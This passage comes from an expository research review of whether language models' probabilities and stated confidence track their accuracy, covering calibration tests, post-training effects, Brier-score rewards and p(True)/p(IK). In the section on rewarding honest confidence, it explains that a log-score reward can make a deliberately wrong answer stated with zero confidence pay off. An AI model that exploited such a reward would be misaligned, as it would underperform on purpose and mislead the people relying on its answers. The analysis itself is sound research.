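**Equal probability.** Suppose Score B is the model's output probability. The 60 answers at 0.95 include three errors, which look exactly like the 57 right answers. Now suppose that some pattern in the model's internal activations flags five of the 60, including all three errors. The accuracy is 40% among the flagged answers and 100% among the rest, so the pattern contains information that the probability lacks. In symbols, a signal $s$ passes the test if

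$$P(\text{correct} \mid p, s) \neq P(\text{correct} \mid p)$$

for at least some values of $p$ and $s$ that occur. If the two sides are always equal, the output probability $p$ already contains everything useful in $s$. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophical paper on AI agents that review their own conclusions, calls a relation of this kind "screening".

Wide bins can make this test too easy. Among answers with output probabilities between 0.9 and 1, those at 0.99 may be right more often than those at 0.91, so even a copy of the output probability would separate right from wrong answers within the bin. With more than two options, the comparison should also account for the whole distribution, because two answers with the same top probability can differ in entropy.

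A related measure from psychology builds on d′, which describes how well someone performs a task, such as telling two images apart. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Liu and colleagues describe the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ as a measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the rating.

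Philosophers have long discussed whether people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning knowledge that an observer couldn't fully recover. Binder and colleagues designed an experiment to look for it in models, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls the standard test. They train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same data. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the second model does.

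In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to errors. They train a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer will be right, and compare it with a classifier that uses another model's internal states on the same question. However, the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so the second classifier could often succeed by detecting whether the other model was right. To remove this advantage, the researchers trained the classifiers on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. If they had also trained only on those questions, the second classifier could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

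The outside predictor must not have too much information, either. A teacher with the answer key can predict a pupil's mistakes better than the pupil can, but the pupil may still know which answers were guesses. A fairer test uses an outsider whose knowledge of the subject is similar to the model's, or checks whether adding the model's signal improves the outsider's predictions.

Murphy's formula is a much easier test, because resolution compares a score only with the overall accuracy. Siegert shows that resolution can fall when the comparison uses more information. With a relative of the Brier score, forecasts of European summer temperatures had a resolution of 0.079 when compared with the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 when the comparison also used the previous year's temperature. For a language model, the equivalent would be a comparison with an outsider who can see that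 some questions are hard. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) removes the advantage of knowing which questions are hard by comparing right and wrong attempts with difficulty held constant.

The evidence on privileged access is mixed so far. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside analyst with the same record predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more informative for predicting their behaviour than other models' explanations. Both studies tested predictions of behaviour, not of errors.

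**Unfamiliar subjects.** A classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong may learn only that the model is good at geography and bad at organic chemistry. This is useful, but anyone could work it out from the marks. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they know the answer to a question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts this work among the early evidence of self-knowledge. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) uses a similar task but keeps whole topics out of the training data. The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, it followed how concentrated the model's answer distribution was, measured as one minus normalized entropy. That measure can't reveal an error that the model consistently makes with high probability.

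If a signal of a model's errors fails on new subjects, the model could still have self-knowledge, because it may have different signals for different subjects. Researchers also debate whether human metacognition is general or specific to a subject. But a signal is much less useful if users need answers marked right or wrong from every new subject before they can interpret it.

Agolli distinguishes between information that a system contains, information it uses to decide whether to keep a conclusion, and information it can use to assess itself. A researcher may be able to read a signal of error from a model's activations even if that signal doesn't affect what the model does. Abstaining on questions that look difficult doesn't show that the model uses the signal, since an outsider could do the same. Better evidence comes from changing the signal while keeping the question fixed, and checking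 whether the model abstains more or less often. Agolli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues as causal evidence of this kind.

Acting on a signal can also do harm. Agolli gives an invented example of 1,000 conclusions that a usually reliable evaluator has warned against, of which only 100 are well-founded. An internal signal determines which conclusions the agent keeps, and a separate self-assessment classifies each one as justified or unjustified. The self-assessment is right about 920 of them. But of the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment classifies as unjustified, 57 are well-founded. Following the self-assessment would therefore discard more good conclusions than bad ones. Agolli suggests sending the disputed conclusions for checking instead. Similarly, a signal used for abstention has to be right in the cases where it would change the decision, and its overall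 accuracy may be a poor guide to those cases.

### The Bayesian objection

These tests assume that a model can have information about its errors that is not reflected in its output probabilities. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them by the rules of probability, can object that an ideal reasoner would have no such information. If the reasoner gives "technical" a probability of 0.84 and chooses it, the probability of being right is also 0.84, because "technical is correct" and "my answer is correct" are the same event. Any hunch or sign of a faulty memory that bore on the answer would already have changed the 0.84.

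*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem that strengthens this view. It concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. The forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If an infinite subset of days is selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows when making each forecast, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will converge. The forecaster thus expects to be calibrated overall, after rainy days, and on days when the data looked strange. Among forecasts of 95%, the forecaster should expect no visible warning sign to separate the hits from the misses.

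On this view, self-knowledge isn't a separate ability. Confidence and self-knowledge differ only because real models fall short of the ideal, and the remedy would be better probabilities. Language models get some training toward better probabilities, since the usual objective for next-token prediction is a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

The certainty in Dawid's theorem, though, is the forecaster's own. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, gives the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd day and on no even day. This person is coherent but will soon be proved wrong. Dawid regarded the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Even if 80% of temperatures turned out higher than a coherent forecaster's medians, when only half should, the forecaster would still have to rule out being miscalibrated. Dawid doubted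 that any coherent forecaster could avoid all possibility of miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. *The calibration question* (1984) defines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, so that every coherent opinion is well calibrated. Under that definition, calibration can't be used to identify a coherent forecaster who is wrong about the world.

Kadane saw less of a paradox. The theorem assumes that the forecaster has decided in advance how to respond to every possible future observation, which no human could do. Kadane thought that someone who had done this could reasonably expect to learn, in the infinitely distant future, everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain.

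Feedback also matters. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without it, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to get 90% or 50% of chemistry questions right. They should be 70% confident in each answer, even though they can be sure that the share they get right won't be close to 70%. A model that answers a benchmark without learning which answers were right is in a similar position.

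A language model's output probabilities estimate how likely a piece of text is, but the objection also assumes that they estimate how likely a claim is to be true. If most of the relevant training text repeats a misconception, even an ideal predictor of that text would give the misconception a high probability. The same model might have learned from other text that the claim is false, and its internal states could then contain information about the error that its output probabilities don't show.

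The Bayesian is right, however, that an ideal reasoner's probabilities would already reflect everything it knows, so no signal would pass the equal-probability test for such a reasoner. The same is true of a model with no information about its errors. The two differ in resolution, which would be as high as the available information allows for the ideal reasoner and could be zero for the ignorant model. A signal that does pass shows that the model has information about its errors that its output probabilities leave out.

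## How closely do probabilities and stated confidence match accuracy?

Next-token training pushes a model's output probabilities toward calibration. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1. The algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty.

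Suppose a certain token comes next in 60% of the passages that look alike to the model. If the model gives it a probability of $q$, and we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

Suppose one of two tokens comes next 60% of the time, and a model gives that token probability $q$. The model's average penalty in training is then $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.673. At $q = 0.7$ it is 0.696, so an overconfident model can reduce its penalty by lowering the probability. A base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, therefore tends to have calibrated token probabilities on text that resembles its training data. In a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter, the model's confidence in its answers can be calibrated too.

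### From tokens to meanings

A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and the penalty applies to tokens, so it isn't obvious that this training should calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains when it does. Consider all the questions on which a model gives 70% of its probability to responses with one meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose that meaning is right on only 60% of them. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of its leading answer by 6/7 and that of every other response by 4/3. The leading answer would then have 60% and the rest 40%, and the average penalty for a whole response would fall by 0.023, as in the token example.

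Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's leading answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The theorem holds for any model, so it doesn't show that training produces calibration. To show that, they assume that next-token training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier proofs support only a weaker form of this assumption.

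Adjusting the probability of a meaning is harder than adjusting the probability of a token, because the model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, which may be "Paris", "It's" or "The". So before it writes anything, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could use such estimates to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find that addition.

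Under this theory, the model only has to predict what it will answer, which it can do without detecting whether the answer is right.

To test the theory, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They tested both base models and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (hard factual questions), GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics problems). The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Each model answered each question 50 times. The confidence score was the agreement among these responses, and the researchers checked only whether the most common answer was correct.

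Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

Reasoning worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. Suppose 20 of 50 solutions reach the right number, while the other 30 make different mistakes and reach many different numbers. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.4. The probability of the final number after a single chain of reasoning errs towards overconfidence, and Ma and colleagues found it to be close to 1. A reasoning model can therefore look overconfident or underconfident depending on whether the tester samples new reasoning for each answer.

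The theory also suggests a way to check calibration without marked answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict had lower calibration errors. If the relation holds for other model families and problems, developers could use it to spot likely miscalibration on questions nobody has marked.

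### What post-training changes

Most people use models that have been trained further to be helpful assistants, a stage called post-training. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The diagrams used the probabilities of all four options, including those the model didn't choose. The points lay close to the diagonal before post-training and much further from it afterwards.

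Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, again scoring all four options. With the same plain prompt, the average ECE was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 when the instruction-tuned models were prompted in the chat format, which labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. Most of the increase therefore came from the training rather than the format. The ECE also varied widely between models. With the chat format, it was 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

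Post-training combines several methods, and they don't all affect calibration in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good responses and continues to use the cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own responses and makes those with high rewards more likely. For example, the reward may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that A is right for 60% of similar-looking questions and B for the other 40%. If the model answers A with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

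$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi$$

If answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B is correct the other 40%, cross-entropy training would lead a model to give A a probability of $\pi = 0.6$. A model that picked its answers with those probabilities would be right only 52% of the time, while one that always answered A would be right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers is therefore highest at $\pi = 1$, where the output probability no longer reflects how often A is correct.

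Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

Two studies from 2026 each applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same starting models. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) used Qwen3-4B and seven tasks, including news classification, commonsense questions, trivia and school mathematics. For classification, it measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For free-text answers, it used p(True) with "Yes" and "No" in place of "True" and "False". *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance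 in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 commonsense questions or 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. It measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. Both studies used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

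The table shows the ECE for Xie and colleagues' average over seven tasks and for Yaldiz and colleagues' largest model:

| Test | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, Qwen3-4B | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (not used in training), Qwen3-8B | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation, Qwen3-8B | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
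| XSTest (not used in training), Qwen3-8B | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

Supervised fine-tuning had the lowest ECE in every row, and GRPO also improved on the starting model. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their figures don't fully support this. With GRPO, ECE fell by 0.028 while accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly at nearly the same confidence. AUROC hardly changed with GRPO (0.806 to 0.809), fell to 0.785 with DPO and rose to 0.879 with supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B had already had reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results show that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but not how much the original reinforcement learning had damaged it.

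Supervised fine-tuning made the model's confidence scores more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model do this for trivia questions when its confidence was below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

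Yaldiz and colleagues investigated why GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, didn't fix the overconfidence. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before GRPO training. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, and almost none of the samples had answers with lower confidence.

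They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer that the new reasoning supported, and again gave it a probability close to 1. The final token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, even when that reasoning is about another question. This also explains why the probabilities of the answer tokens were such poor confidence scores in the mathematics experiments of Ma and colleagues.

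The experiment also exposes a weakness in the comparison between the two training methods. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the supervised models to answer immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the difference in ECE may come from the reasoning rather than the training objective. Neither study tested further training on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large commercial models remains uncertain.

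To improve calibration, Yaldiz and colleagues kept GRPO for the reasoning but used a separate cross-entropy loss for the final token. The target was a probability of 1 for the model's answer if it was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.148 to 0.106 but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. On OpenBookQA, the ECE fell from 0.049 to 0.018 and accuracy rose slightly.

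### Confidence as generated text

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. A model writes "80% sure" as it writes any other text, by choosing one likely token after another. The number depends on the question, the answer and the kinds of statements the model has learned to produce in such a context. No step copies the output probability of the answer into the text, so a model can give an answer a probability of 0.99 and then write "70%". It can also write "70%" on one run and "90%" on the next.

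A model's stated confidence can still be useful. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Most of the companies didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers used the agreement among ten samples instead and compared it with the percentage the model wrote next to its answer.

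This table gives the ECE for two of the models. In the last column, the model wrote four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess it rated most probable.

| Model and questions | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
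| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues are often cited for finding that stated confidence cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half, but with one guess it did so only on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, most of the gain came from asking for four guesses. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Claude 1 was an exception to the general improvement in ECE. On SciQ, its ECE rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it stated its confidence in a single guess.

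Better calibration didn't necessarily mean a better ranking of answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones, and averaged this over all possible cut-offs. For ChatGPT's single guesses, stated confidence was closer to the accuracy than sampling was, but it picked out errors only about as well on TriviaQA (0.879 against 0.869 for sampling) and SciQ (0.744 against 0.752). The gain was clear only on TruthfulQA, where stated confidence scored 0.545 and sampling 0.418.

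More recent results are less favourable to stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, for six instruction-tuned models in the chat format, the average ECE was 0.22 with option probabilities but 0.61 with stated percentages. However, they asked the models for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, three of which were always wrong, while Tian and colleagues asked only about answers the models had chosen. Such differences in design may explain why studies comparing the two scores disagree.

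### Whose answer, and which persona?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it, and not only on the evidence for it. They presented the same answers to the same MMLU questions either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence with p(True), a percentage, and words from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

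With every method, the six open-weight models were more confident in answers labelled as their own. The average difference was 0.16 for p(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the same, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. Its ECE was also 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers labelled as its own. Chatbots often defer to their users' opinions, which would have produced the opposite result.

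Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For the open-weight models, the total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options were labelled as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

A model could have a good reason to trust its own answers more, because if it usually gets 80% of such questions right, the fact that it picked an answer is evidence for that answer. But in the MMLU test, the researchers presented all four options as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones, so the label was not evidence that an option was correct. The request for a percentage also mentioned "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the label. Tests on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed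 options gave similar results, with average differences between 0.08 and 0.20.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This is easy to do and reduced the ECE in their tests, but almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will reduce its ECE. Their plots show little separation between right and wrong answers, whether the answer is presented as the user's or the model's, so the method seems to correct the level of confidence more than it improves the model's ability to find errors.

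Assigning a model a persona can also change the confidence it states. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, and ranged from high-school and college level in MMLU to GPQA, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. The models saw ten questions at a time and estimated how many they could answer. They answered the questions in a separate prompt. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

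Llama and Claude also gave lower estimates for female than for male personas, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The results for race are unclear, because Xu and colleagues describe the Asian persona as more confident than others in one place and underconfident in another.

The same study found that models were less overconfident on hard questions when the prompt asked them to estimate their score but not to answer the questions. For GPT-4o on GPQA physics, this lowered the ECE from 0.32 to 0.21. For Llama on college biology, where it got about 90% right, it raised the ECE from 0.05 to 0.17. The method lowers confidence in general, which helps only where confidence was too high. Because each estimate covers ten questions together, it can't show which answers are wrong.

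### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. The usual reward for reasoning models depends only on whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

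$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected cost of the Brier term is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as derived earlier, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore again $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

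Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, the expected reward for honest confidence is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is −0.19, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0. When the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would therefore do better on average to give a deliberately wrong answer and state a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that rules with bounded penalties avoid this problem if the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

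The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether answers from the model trained with the usual reward were right.

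| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the share of wrong answers on both HotpotQA and the other sets, so the model must have stated almost 100% confidence every time. Compared with the base model's, the ECE rose on the six unfamiliar sets but fell on HotpotQA, because accuracy improved there. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but by this measure it did so only on the unfamiliar sets.

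The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the change in reward. Prompting a model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The improvement in discrimination was much smaller. On HotpotQA, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.21, while a constant confidence equal to the accuracy would have scored 0.24. The average probability of the answer tokens from the model with the usual reward ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence did. This average probability had an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36.

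It is also unclear how much of the trained confidence is self-knowledge. When a HotpotQA question is missing the paragraphs needed to answer it, any reader can predict that the answer will probably be wrong. The classifier, which judged another model's answers, had nearly the same AUROC there as the trained model (0.66 against 0.69). On the six other sets, the trained model led more clearly (0.68 against 0.58), which is better evidence that it used information about its own answers. However, the two scored different answers, so the classifier is only a rough version of the outside-predictor test. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's stated confidence in mutually exclusive answers often still added up to more than 100%.

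## Do models know more about their errors than their output probabilities show?

Much of the research on whether language models can recognize their own errors builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It tested whether base models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge whether an answer they had already given was correct, and whether they could predict from the question alone if they would get it right.

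### p(True) and p(IK)

The first method is p(True), the score from Ma and colleagues' experiments in which a model classifies its own answer as true or false. For example, if a model names James Monroe as the third president of the United States, it gets the question again with "James Monroe" as a proposed answer.

p(True) is also an output probability, but for a different question. The probability of "James Monroe" is how likely the model is to write that name, while p(True) is how likely it is to write "True" when shown the name and asked whether it is correct. The two can differ a lot when a right answer has unusual wording, because the model is unlikely to write that text but may still classify it as true. p(True) may therefore provide information that the answer's probability doesn't.

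Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers in trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. Answers with a p(True) above 0.5, meaning the model gave them a better than even chance of being correct, were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short. Some of that gain probably comes from agreement among the samples, because five samples roughly indicate the model's output distribution.

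Without marked examples in the prompt, p(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty marked examples fixed much of this, but it improved calibration more than AUROC. The examples came from the test set itself, so the good calibration applies to tasks for which somebody has already marked some answers.

The second method is called p(IK), short for the probability that "I know". The researchers added a small output layer to the model and sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 of them were right, the target for that question was 20/30. They trained one version of the largest model only on TriviaQA and another on four tasks. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

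| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

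The version trained on trivia ranked questions from every new task better than chance, but the scores themselves were often wrong. On arithmetic, its AUROC was higher than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

p(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. This is sensible behaviour, but any reader could see that the article contained the answer.

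### What trained confidence follows

Yax and colleagues studied what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams) and computer-generated arithmetic. Versions with four and ten options brought the total to five datasets. The models answered without reasoning, so their accuracy on a question was the probability they gave to the correct option.

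The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering, using small adapters inside the network and a linear readout at its end. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing. Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73, though some of the improvement may be due to the switch from written percentages to a readout.

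The trained confidence often matched output consistency, which the paper defines as one minus normalized entropy, more closely than it matched accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. What looks like self-knowledge that works on new topics may therefore reflect how consistent the model's outputs are.

The distinction matters most for confident errors. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each. Its output consistency is 0.88 whether or not B is correct, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. But its accuracy is 0.97 if B is correct and 0.01 if another option is. A confidence score that follows output consistency will be high in both cases.

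On MedMCQA, Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident on many questions that it almost always got wrong. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though its true accuracy often did.

The pattern was the opposite on arithmetic with four options, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number. The training questions included harder multiplications and sums with one-digit numbers, so the test topic differed little from the training material.

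To check whether similarity to the training data explained the difference, the researchers tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic gave confidence scores that followed accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on the science and medical questions. For models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, confidence followed output consistency on all five datasets. Across more than 38,000 individual questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer confidence was to output consistency rather than accuracy.

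The models' confidence began to follow output consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but on new topics their confidence still followed output consistency. When the researchers read confidence from the middle of the network, it still followed output consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy. The network therefore represents how consistent its output will be well before it computes the output probabilities.

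Yax and colleagues call tracking output consistency a first-person form of metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. They call tracking accuracy a third-person form, because an observer could learn it from the model's past results. Neither meets the tests of self-knowledge set out earlier, because output consistency is a function of the output probabilities and an outside predictor could learn to track accuracy from marked answers. But the correlations show only whether confidence is closer to output consistency or to accuracy. Finding out whether confidence contains any other information would require comparing right and wrong answers with the same output consistency.

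The paper gives a reason to expect that models know little more about their errors than their output probabilities show. A model can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a truth, and the two may then produce the same internal signal. People may have a similar limitation. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that human confidence in perceptual judgments followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

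*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports better results on new subjects, with fine-tuning improving both calibration and discrimination on unseen questions, including medical and legal ones. The two findings are compatible. A model that usually knows its subject is more often right when its answers to a question mostly agree, so learning to report that consistency helps on new subjects too. But training models to rate their confidence on single questions did not help them compare their confidence on two questions, and training on comparisons did not improve the single ratings. Training on several such tasks at once helped more widely.

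### When does checking an answer help?

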